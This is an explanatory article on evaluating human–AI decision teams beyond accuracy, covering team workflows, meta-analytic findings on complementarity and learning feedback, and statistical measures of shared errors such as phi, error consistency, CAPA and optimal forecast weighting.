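# Measuring human–AI team performance beyond accuracy: error correlation, calibration and decision variance

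## Joint decisions by people and AI, and what accuracy leaves out

A human–AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose judgements together produce a decision. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has marked, and a content moderator ruling on posts that an automatic filter could not settle. Researchers mostly grade these teams by accuracy, the share of cases the team gets right, and compare it with the accuracy of the person and the model each working alone. However, teams with the same accuracy can have very different patterns of error.

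### Three ways to build a team

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces the vast majority of human–AI teams to three workflows. By far the most popular is AI assistance, in which a person sees the model's output and then decides. The radiologist works this way, and so does anyone who talks a problem over with a chatbot before deciding.

Within this workflow, the timing of the advice varies. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) distinguishes advice shown with the case, advice shown only after the person has committed to a first answer, advice given on request, and advice given after a delay. The timing affects what the researcher can measure. When the person answers first, the researcher obtains both an unaided and an aided judgement from the same person on the same case. If the advice is on the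 screen from the start, the researcher has to estimate the unaided answer from other people or other cases.

In the second workflow, combination, the person and the model answer separately and a rule merges their answers. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a project that identified images of supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. With one person and one model, a plain vote ties whenever they disagree, so the rule needs more information. One published rule takes the probability that the model gives each possible answer and multiplies it by how often the person gave the same reply in past cases where that answer was the true one. The rule assumes that, for a given true answer, the person's reply is independent of the model's output, and accuracy figures cannot be used to test this.

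In the remaining workflow, delegation, a router sends each case to either the person or the model, and only that member decides. In content moderation on online platforms, for example, a model usually detects the obviously prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones. If all errors are equally bad, the best router sends a case to the person whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely answer, given the information available to the model. The person's chance can be higher only if they have information the model lacks, such as how a patient has changed over the years.

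### Augmentation and complementarity

Suppose a reader and a model each classify the same 1,000 scans as showing disease or not. Working alone, the reader gets 800 right and the model gets 850 right. The reader then classifies the scans with the model's advice and gets 830 right. This team shows augmentation, because it does better than the reader alone. It does not show complementarity, which requires doing better than both the reader and the model alone, in this case by getting more than 850 right.

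Augmentation is easy to achieve when the model is the stronger member of the team. The reader could gain five points by copying all of the model's answers, but Steyvers and Kumar remark that this would raise the question of why the reader is needed, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Most people who expect a team to be worthwhile have complementarity in mind, which some papers call synergy.

### What the experiments found

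Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Because the experiments scored performance in different units, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a correction for small samples. Their statistical model grouped effect sizes by experiment to account for dependence between results from the same experiment.

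Teams did better than people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The typical team therefore showed augmentation without complementarity. The first figure may be too high, since the researchers found signs that results favoring teams over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the second. However, the second baseline is demanding, because nobody knows for certain before the experiment whether the person or the AI will do better.

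Results varied widely around both averages, and the kind of task accounts for part of that variation. When participants chose among fixed options, the team did worse than its better member (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not (34 effect sizes, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision tasks both made the complete decision and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to confirm or rule out this explanation.

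Relative skill made a larger difference. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46); when the AI was better, the team did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one research group show this contrast, with the same interface and an AI accuracy of 73% in both. In sorting images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The scores fit another explanation equally well, which is that people and the AI made mistakes on different birds, while people who did little better than chance on the reviews could add little to the AI's judgments.

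The experiments of 2020 to 2023 mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. As of 26 October 2026 their collection held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better member (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, came with a test of the AI alone, so most of this newer literature cannot be used to test for complementarity. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and such a pipeline can misclassify a design or extract a wrong number. Still, the two nearly separate sets of evidence show the same pattern. The collection includes only peer-reviewed experiments,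 so the models tested lag behind those now in use. Teams that divided the labour did better on both comparisons, though that association, too, may reflect other features of the experiments.

### Did the experiments let people learn?

A person who never finds out which answers were right is unlikely to learn when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis with this in mind. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never saw the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer as they went along. Those ten papers supplied 98 of the 370 effect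 sizes.

The researchers then compared the results with and without feedback, and looked separately at the studies in which the AI explained its output.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Team against its better member, g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
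| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with a positive team result only when people also received feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. However, the interval for the gain from explanations with feedback includes zero. The firmest result in the table is the clear loss associated with explanations without feedback.

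None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The comparison is therefore between studies, and those that gave feedback may differ from the rest in the task, the participants or the quality of the AI. Immediate feedback is possible only where the right answer is known at once, and researchers who provide it may also tend to pick tasks that people can learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, lists only ten studies that gave feedback. One of them, on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions, contributed 36 effect sizes. Only four of the ten showed explanations, so anything else those four had in common would look like an effect of feedback.

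Berger and colleagues tried to rule out rival explanations by adding the characteristics coded in 2024 to the analysis, one at a time. The direction of the effects held in all 12 models. This guards against each of those characteristics on its own, but not against one that nobody coded. In three studies with data on every trial, participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from, which makes the proposed mechanism more believable. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

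*Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, an October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls the earlier verdict on teams "overly pessimistic". That is a fair hypothesis about future experiments, but the 2024 average still holds for the existing ones as they were run. All of those took place in laboratories or online, whereas a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a reading was right, or never find out.

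### What two accuracy figures cannot settle

Steyvers and Kumar explain that a team can fail to achieve complementarity for two reasons. The person's and the AI's answers may lack the potential for it, or the potential may exist but the person relies on the wrong answer too often. These problems have different remedies, and accuracy does not show which one a team needs.

In the invented example of 1,000 scans, the reader errs on 200 and the model on 150. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever the two differ, would fail only on the scans that both get wrong. It would get 850 scans right, the same as the model alone, if the reader also missed all 150 of the scans the model gets wrong, and all 1,000 right if the two had no errors in common. The chooser's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85% to 100%, while the reader's stays at 80% and the model's at 85%. In general,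 for two members with accuracies *a* and *b*, the perfect chooser's accuracy lies between the larger of the two and *a* + *b*, or 100% if that is smaller.

How well the team did in getting 830 scans right depends on how much the two members' errors overlap. If they overlap completely, no way of choosing between the two answers could have beaten the model, and the team lost accuracy only by departing from it. If they don't overlap at all, one member had the right answer on every scan, and the team failed to use it on 170. Real cases fall in between. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.5% for committees of human raters, 65.3% for a model and 78.0% for a perfect chooser between them. Locating a team in this range requires the joint outcomes table, which records the share of cases on which both members are right, only one is, or neither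 is.

Statisticians would call the missing information here error correlation. They distinguish it from bias and variance, which an accuracy figure also leaves out.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. A reader who calls disease too often is biased towards false alarms, and a second reader with the same habit will not correct the first. Variance is inconsistency in the answers given to the same scan, whether by different readers or by one reader on different days. Two readers can have equal accuracy and very unequal variance. Suppose two readers each judge the same 1,000 scans. The first misjudges the same 200 every time. The second is always right on 500 easy scans and right six times in ten on the 500 hard ones, so both average 800 correct answers. If each reads all the scans twice, judging them afresh each time, the first reader gives the same answers both times, while the second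 gives different answers on about 240 scans. A majority vote over many readings would make the second reader much more accurate but would not help the first.

Finally, error correlation describes whether two sources tend to make errors on the same cases. If the reader's and the model's errors were independent, the model would also fail on about 15% of the 200 scans the reader got wrong, or 30 scans. A larger number means that the errors are positively correlated. This could happen because some images are blurred, or because the model learned from the labels of readers with the same blind spots.

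Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that a team's performance depends on how often the AI errs and on whether the person knows when it does. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a single accuracy figure gives no special weight to rare errors with grave consequences, though preventing such errors may be the reason for keeping a person involved.

Accuracy does not show whether the person and the model fail on the same cases. It also does not show whether the team's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the team is right nine times in ten when it says it is 90% sure. Nor does it show whether two people given the same scan and the same advice would reach the same decision. If they would not, the outcome depends on who was on duty, an unwanted variation that psychologists call noise. Measuring all three requires both members' separate judgements of the same cases, a stated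 confidence for each decision, and more than one person's decision on each case. A study can report accuracy without collecting these data.

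## Measuring whether people and models fail on the same cases

To measure how much two members' errors overlap, the researcher counts the cases that both get wrong. This requires each member's separate answer to every case and a reference answer to mark them against. The person must answer without seeing the model's output, because seeing it may lead them to repeat the model's errors. Suppose that in the invented example the reader and the model are both wrong on 90 of the 1,000 scans. Since the reader is wrong on 200 scans in total and the model on 150, the rest of the joint outcomes table can be found by subtraction.

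| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Reader wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

### What a perfect chooser could add

Choosing between the person's answer and the model's affects accuracy only on the 170 scans where one is right and the other wrong. Shi and colleagues divide such cases into the opportunity, where the person is right and the model wrong (60 scans, or 6%), and the risk, where the person is wrong and the model right (110 scans, or 11%). These names make sense when the model's answer is the default, because switching to the person's answer corrects an error on the 60 scans and introduces one on the 110. The accuracy of any rule for choosing between the two answers therefore equals the model's accuracy, plus the percentage of all scans that are opportunity cases where the rule picks the person, minus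 the percentage that are risk cases where it picks the person.

A perfect chooser picks the correct answer whenever the person or the model has it, so it gets 850 + 60 = 910 scans right. The oracle gain is its accuracy minus the better member's, here 6 percentage points. This gain always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk. The person's accuracy is the share of cases both get right plus the opportunity, and the model's is the same share plus the risk. The perfect chooser's accuracy is that share plus the opportunity and the risk, so subtracting the better member's accuracy leaves the smaller of the two.

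These counts make the team's 830 correct answers look worse than before. If the reader never changed an answer that the model agreed with, the team got 740 of the undisputed scans right and 90 of the 170 disputed ones. Choosing at random between the two answers on each disputed scan would have got 85 right on average, and always siding with the model would have got 110 right.

In the table, the reader is right on 60 of the 150 scans the model gets wrong (40%) and on 740 of the 850 it gets right (87%). Shi and colleagues report these two proportions separately because advice can raise a person's overall accuracy while lowering the share of model errors the person catches.

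Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose the same table as an audit for hospitals considering a language model. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan before they see any model output, the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators mark both against a standard chosen in advance. Because the clinician's answer is the default here, "rescue potential" means the cases on which only the clinician is wrong, which Shi and colleagues call risk, and "substitution risk" means the cases on which only the model is wrong, which they call opportunity.

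### Error covariance and phi

Opportunity and risk depend on how accurate the two members are as well as on how their errors overlap. To isolate the overlap, Shi and colleagues compare the joint failures with the number that independent errors would produce:

error covariance = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(model wrong)

In the example this is 0.09 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.06. Independent errors give zero, and errors that coincide less often than that give a negative value. The covariance feeds directly into both cells of disagreement:

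opportunity = person's accuracy × model's error rate − covariance

risk = model's accuracy × person's error rate − covariance

If the accuracies are fixed, any rise in covariance lowers the opportunity, the risk and therefore the oracle gain by the same amount. For the scans, the opportunity is 0.80 × 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.06 and the risk is 0.85 × 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.11, which match the counts above.

A covariance of 0.06 is hard to judge by itself, because how large it can be depends on the error rates. The phi coefficient rescales it to a correlation. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two columns of ones and zeros that record whether each member was wrong. For accuracies *a* and *b*, it equals the covariance divided by the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*). The table below keeps the reader at 80% accuracy and the model at 85%, and changes only the number of scans both get wrong. Its last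 column, error consistency, is a similar measure explained later.

| Both wrong | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle gain | Covariance | Phi | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 scans | 15% | 20% | 15 points | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 30 scans (independent) | 12% | 17% | 12 points | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90 scans | 6% | 11% | 6 points | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 150 scans | 0% | 5% | 0 points | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

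In the bottom row, phi is only 0.84 even though the oracle gain is zero. Phi is below 1 because the reader makes 50 more errors than the model, so their errors cannot match completely. The model is already right on those 50 scans, so the reader cannot improve the result there. Interpreting phi therefore requires both accuracies, since a value below 1 could otherwise be mistaken for a useful difference.

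Amoei and colleagues recommend a simpler comparison, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, alongside a correlation coefficient. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases, so the ratio is 2.1. They suggest a hospital might turn down a model whose ratio exceeds 1.2.

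When errors are rare, this ratio can look alarming next to the other measures. Phi in the same example is only 0.10, and making the errors fully independent would raise the oracle gain only from 6.0 to 6.8 points. The ratio still matters to a hospital because about 15 patients in 1,000 get a wrong answer from both, compared with the seven expected if errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues would also set a separate, stricter limit for cases where an error does serious harm, since overlap matters more there than in complaints that clear up by themselves.

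Zero covariance is a useful reference point but a poor prediction, because some inputs are harder than others. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests and failed together far more often than independence predicted. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 scans are so easy that neither the reader nor the model ever misses them, and that on the 500 hard ones the reader errs 40% of the time and the model 30%, independently of each other. Their accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but they now fail together on 60 scans, twice the number expected from their overall error rates, and phi is 0.21. A positive phi therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the reader's blind spots.

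Correlations between people's and models' correctness tend to be positive and moderate. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. Correctness correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models. Shi and colleagues also found a lower correlation for human–model pairs (0.41) than for a pair of models (0.60).

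### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in another paper called *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for a different purpose, to test whether people and image-recognition networks use the same strategy, which accuracy cannot show. Their measure adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, and applies it to whether each answer was right rather than to the answer itself.

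The calculation starts with observed agreement, the share of cases on which both members are right or both are wrong. For the scans this is 0.74 + 0.09 = 0.83. Two independent sources with the same accuracies would also agree fairly often, with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which here is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that could lie beyond it:

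error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the scans, the result is 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41. The raw agreement of 83% makes the two members look much more similar, but most of that agreement follows from both being right most of the time.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that the formula for error consistency can be written as twice the covariance divided by one minus the expected agreement. Error consistency and phi are therefore the same covariance, scaled differently. They are equal when the two accuracies are equal, and otherwise error consistency is slightly closer to zero. The choice between them matters little in most human–AI studies.

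In one of the 2020 experiments, people and networks classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between people. A standard network and one designed to resemble the primate visual system each scored below 0.07 against people, but 0.71 against each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies. They note that high consistency would not prove that two systems use the same strategy, since they could make the same errors for different reasons.

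That gap has narrowed for the best recent models. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. They found that 34 models were more accurate than the people, and four of those 34 also matched the average error consistency between two people (0.49). This is a success for researchers who want a model of human vision but a warning for anyone assembling a human–AI team, because a model that fails on the same images as people gives each fewer chances to correct the other's errors.

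### How accuracy limits the scale

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, examined how much error consistency still depends on accuracy. If only the person or only the model is perfect, error consistency is zero, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. It can reach 1 only when their accuracies are equal. A person who is right on 95% of cases and a model that is right on 60% cannot score above about 0.15, even if the model misses every case the person misses. A low score may therefore reflect a difference in skill and be weak evidence of which cases each finds hard.

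Klein and colleagues also explain error consistency in terms of copying. They suppose that one source copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of cases and otherwise performs independently. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, it equals that share multiplied by a factor that accounts for the difference and depends on who copies whom. The value of 0.41 for the scans would arise if the model copied the reader on about 38% of scans, or if the reader copied the model on about 47%. The copying is hypothetical, but it helps interpret the score and lets researchers simulate data when they plan a study.

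The factor disappears when the source being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore advise choosing material on which people score about 50% when comparing them with several models of different accuracy. Elsewhere they recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, to avoid ceiling effects and keep participants motivated, but a study cannot follow both recommendations at once. For a team that will work on real scans, neither recommendation justifies replacing the ordinary mix of cases with harder ones, because the measured opportunity and risk would then apply to a different workload.

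### Which published rankings hold up

Every quantity calculated from the joint outcomes table is an estimate from a sample of cases. Geirhos and colleagues simulated independent observers to show how far error consistency can differ from zero by chance. The simulations help determine whether a score differs from zero, but not how precise it is or whether one model's score really exceeds another's.

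Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for error consistency. A computer draws as many cases as the study had, with replacement, keeping the two members' results on each case together. It recalculates error consistency, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. For the 1,000 scans, the interval around 0.41 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.49. With 200 scans and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.58. They suggest at least 1,000 trials for each source as a rule of thumb. They also found that with few trials and accuracies close to 0% or 100%, the estimates are too low on average.

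Klein and colleagues then reanalysed two well-known comparisons. One of them, Model-VS-Human, is a benchmark in which people and 52 image-recognition models classified pictures degraded in 17 ways. Its ranking averages the error consistency between each model and typically four to six people, over many conditions of 160 to 640 images each. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation, and the results still supported the main conclusion that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people. The order of the models was much less certain, because each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

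Most of the ranking still holds under resampling. Over 10,000 resamples, Kendall's tau between the original and resampled orders averaged 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, so on average about 94% of pairs kept their order. The paper gives this figure as 88%, which mistakes tau for the share of pairs in the same order. Models far apart in the list are probably in the right order, but close neighbours may not be.

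The second comparison was Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain. One of its tests measures error consistency with people. Among the 30 highest-scoring models on that test, a vision model trained to match images with captions came first. The intervals for the rest were so wide that any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues simulated the data for this result because the benchmark does not store the models' answers to individual images. They had to assume an accuracy for each model, and used the middle of the range that its score allowed.

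Checking whether intervals overlap is also a fairly insensitive test of whether two models differ. Both models saw the same images, so an unusually easy or hard sample raises or lowers both scores. Athreya and Malladi note that bootstrapping the difference between two models would give a tighter interval than comparing their separate ones. Some models ranked next to each other might therefore be distinguishable even though their intervals overlap.

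Cases that both the person and the model get wrong are rare, so a hospital needs a large sample to estimate their rate. In the worked example of Amoei and colleagues, 1,000 cases contain 15 of these joint failures, and the confidence interval for their rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Suppose a hospital accepts a model only if the whole interval lies below 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. A person and model whose errors are independent would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A pair may therefore fail an audit of ordinary size only because the hospital examined too few cases.

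### The same wrong answer, or different ones

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. If the only options are disease or no disease, two wrong answers must be identical. With five possible diagnoses, the reader and the model can give different wrong answers, and error consistency still counts this as agreement. Amoei and colleagues would send such a case to an independent second clinician, because the disagreement shows that something is wrong, whereas two identical wrong diagnoses would seem to confirm each other.

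Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed misclassification agreement, which measures how similar two sources' wrong answers are on the cases both get wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied it alongside error consistency to the Model-VS-Human images. On mildly degraded images, people agreed with one another more than with the models about which images were hard. But for several models, when the model and a person failed on the same image, their wrong answers were nearly as similar as those of two people. Misclassification agreement is less informative on clear images because there are few joint errors to compare.

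*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that covers all cases at once. CAPA keeps the formula for error consistency but redefines its two terms, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance. It was designed for language models answering multiple-choice questions, where each model assigns a probability to every option.

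For observed agreement, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for a question, and averages over all questions. The result is the chance that the two would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement uses the average probability that each model assigns to the correct option, *p*₁ and *p*₂, in place of accuracy. It also assumes that an independent model would spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With *k* options per question, this gives

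expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

When there are many wrong options, two independent models that are both wrong will seldom pick the same one. Dividing by *k* − 1 accounts for this.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two questions that have two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct on the first question but not on the second. Both models therefore get the first question right and the second wrong, so error consistency is 1.00. CAPA is 0.21 because the models differ in how sure they are and neither is certain.

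People usually give a single answer rather than a probability for each option. Researchers can still compute CAPA by assigning a probability of 1 to the chosen answer. With two options, CAPA then equals error consistency, but with more options it also distinguishes matching wrong answers from different ones. Suppose the reader and the model choose among five diagnoses, with the same accuracies as before and 90 cases that both get wrong. Error consistency is 0.41 whether or not their wrong diagnoses match. CAPA is 0.46 if they always give the same wrong diagnosis in those 90 cases and 0.17 if they never do.

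When CAPA uses full probabilities, it responds to confidence as well as similarity. For example, a model that assigns 80% to its preferred answer on every two-option question, and is right 80% of the time, scores only 0.26 when compared with an exact copy of itself. Goel and colleagues accept that the score approaches 1 only as probabilities approach certainty, and consider it more precise for that reason. Someone who wants to know whether two members fail on the same cases would do better to leave out the probabilities or report both versions.

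### Errors in numerical estimates

Some judgements are quantities, such as the size of a tumour or the chance that an event will happen, and can't simply be marked right or wrong. For these, the counterpart of phi is the correlation of residuals, where a residual is an estimate minus the true value. Suppose, in another invented example, that a reader and a model each estimate the sizes of the same five tumours. The reader's errors are +2, +1, −1, 0 and −2 millimetres, and the model's are +1, +2, 0, −1 and −2. The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.80, so the reader and the model tend to miss in the same direction on the same tumours.

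The estimates themselves correlate at more than 0.99 in this example because both members can tell a large tumour from a small one, so that correlation doesn't show whether they make the same errors. Constant bias does not change the residual correlation. If the model added three millimetres to every measurement, the residual correlation would still be 0.80, so a study also needs to report each member's average error.

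*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) measured residual correlations between forecasts by people and language models. The errors correlated strongly on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and more modestly on the TESS studies, a collection of social-science experiments. The researchers then prompted the models in several ways to think differently from people. Across 12 combinations of prompt and task, the correlation turned negative only once, when they asked a model for contrarian reasoning on the TESS studies.

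When people and models forecast yes-or-no events, part of a strong correlation between their errors may come from luck that no forecaster could have foreseen. The outcome counts as 1 or 0, so an unlikely outcome can give every forecaster a large error at once. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters each say 60% or 80% at random, independently of each other, their departures from the correct probability are unrelated. Yet their residuals (outcome minus forecast) correlate at about 0.95 because both contain the same outcome.

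### Which measure answers which question

If a study reports the four counts of the joint outcomes table, readers can calculate the opportunity, the risk, the oracle gain, phi and error consistency. They cannot work backwards from phi or error consistency alone, because the same value can occur with very different gains. The remaining measures require the individual answers to each case.

| Question | Measure | Report beside it |
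|---|---|---|
| How much could a perfect choice between the two answers add? | Oracle gain | Opportunity and risk |
| How often does the person get right what the model gets wrong? | Person's accuracy on the model's errors | Person's accuracy on the other cases |
| How often does neither have the right answer? | Share of cases both get wrong | The share expected from independent errors |
| Do errors coincide more than the accuracies explain? | Phi or error consistency | Both accuracies and a confidence interval |
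| When both are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer? | Misclassification agreement | The number of joint errors |
| Do two models give similar probabilities, allowing for their accuracy? | CAPA | The version without probabilities |
| Do numerical estimates miss in the same direction? | Correlation of residuals | Each member's average error |

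## How error correlation limits what a team can gain

The harm from shared errors is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates, because a team can average two numbers instead of choosing one.

### The best weighted average of two estimates

In an invented example, a reader and a model estimate the volume of the same tumours in millilitres. Neither is biased, so each one's errors average zero. The reader's errors have a standard deviation *s*₁ of 10, the model's have a standard deviation *s*₂ of 8, and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of errors. The team gives the reader's estimate a weight *w* and the model's estimate the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The error of the combined estimate is the same weighted average of the two errors, and its variance is

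error variance = *w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*₁*s*₂

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight for the reader:

best *w* = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

Putting this weight back into the variance gives the lowest value that any weighted average can reach:

lowest error variance = *s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

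Bates and Granger derived these results in 1969 for combining forecasts. The table applies them to the tumours and adds the simple average, which gives both estimates a weight of one half. The model alone has an error variance of 64.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the reader | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 39 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 54 | 57 |
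| 0.8 | 0 | 64 | 73 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 61 | 77 |

With independent errors, the best weighted average reduces the typical error from 8 millilitres to about 6.2. A correlation of 0.4 removes more than half of the reduction in variance, and a correlation of 0.8 removes all of it. A team that always weights the two estimates equally does worse than the model alone once the correlation exceeds 0.575.

The gain disappears at a correlation of 0.8 because that is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 8 to 10. A weighted average moves the model's estimate towards the reader's, which helps only if the reader's estimate tends to lie on the same side of the model's as the truth. For a given error by the model, the reader's average error is *r* *s*₁/*s*₂ times as large. At a correlation of 0.4 this factor is 0.5, so when the model is 5 millilitres too high, the reader is on average only 2.5 too high,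 and moving towards the reader helps. At 0.8 the factor is 1. The reader's error then equals the model's on average, with some added scatter, so the gap between their estimates gives no information about where the truth lies.

When the correlation is above 0.8, the reader tends to err in the same direction as the model but by more. The best rule therefore gives the reader's estimate a negative weight, which means adjusting the model's estimate away from the reader's. At a correlation of 0.9, if the reader's estimate is 60 and the model's is 55, the best combined estimate is 53, which is below both.

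*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that such weights are fragile, because a small error in the estimated correlation can change them a lot. If the team in the example used the weights for a correlation of 0.9 when the true correlation was 0.8, its error variance would be 70, higher than that of the model alone. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which often improves their results, although Radchenko and colleagues found that zero was not always the best cut-off.

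Even when the weights are positive, a poor estimate of the correlation makes them less accurate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes extensive comparisons in which rules that ignored correlations did better than rules that used them. The formula is therefore more useful for judging whether a second source is worth having than for setting exact weights. People who combine the two estimates in their heads may do even worse by counting shared evidence twice, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect.

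### Combining labels and confidence ratings

When team members give labels instead of numbers, their answers cannot be averaged. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that uses each member's confidence to settle disagreements. For each image, it takes the label a person chose, that person's confidence (low, medium or high), and the probability an image-recognition network gave each possible label. The researchers also supply the true labels of some images, which the statistical model uses to learn how much weight to give each member. It then gives the most probable label for each remaining image.

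The researchers assume that each member has a hidden score for every label, which reflects how strongly that member leans towards it. The true label tends to have a higher score than the wrong ones. The network's scores follow directly from its probabilities. Nobody can observe the person's scores, so the researchers assume that people usually choose the label with the highest score and report more confidence when that score is higher.

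The latent correlation is the correlation between the person's and the network's scores for the same label, after allowing for which label is true. If it is high, a picture of a cat that raises the network's score for "bear" tends to raise the person's as well. The researchers estimate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws many sets of values for all the unknown quantities and favours those that fit the data well. The estimate is the average of the drawn correlations, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. A latent correlation is not comparable with phi, which is based only on whether each final answer was right.

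Steyvers and colleagues also use "complementarity" in an unusual sense. They call a person and a network complementary if together they outperform both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Ability, written *h* for the person and *m* for the network, is how far the true label's score is above the other labels' scores, relative to the random spread of the scores. A pair's accuracy rises with its combined ability.

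| Pair | Square of the combined ability |
|---|---|
| Person and network, with correlation *r* | (*h*² + *m*² − 2*r* *h* *m*) / (1 − *r*²) |
| Two people | 2*h*² / (1 + correlation between people) |
| Two networks | 2*m*² / (1 + correlation between networks) |

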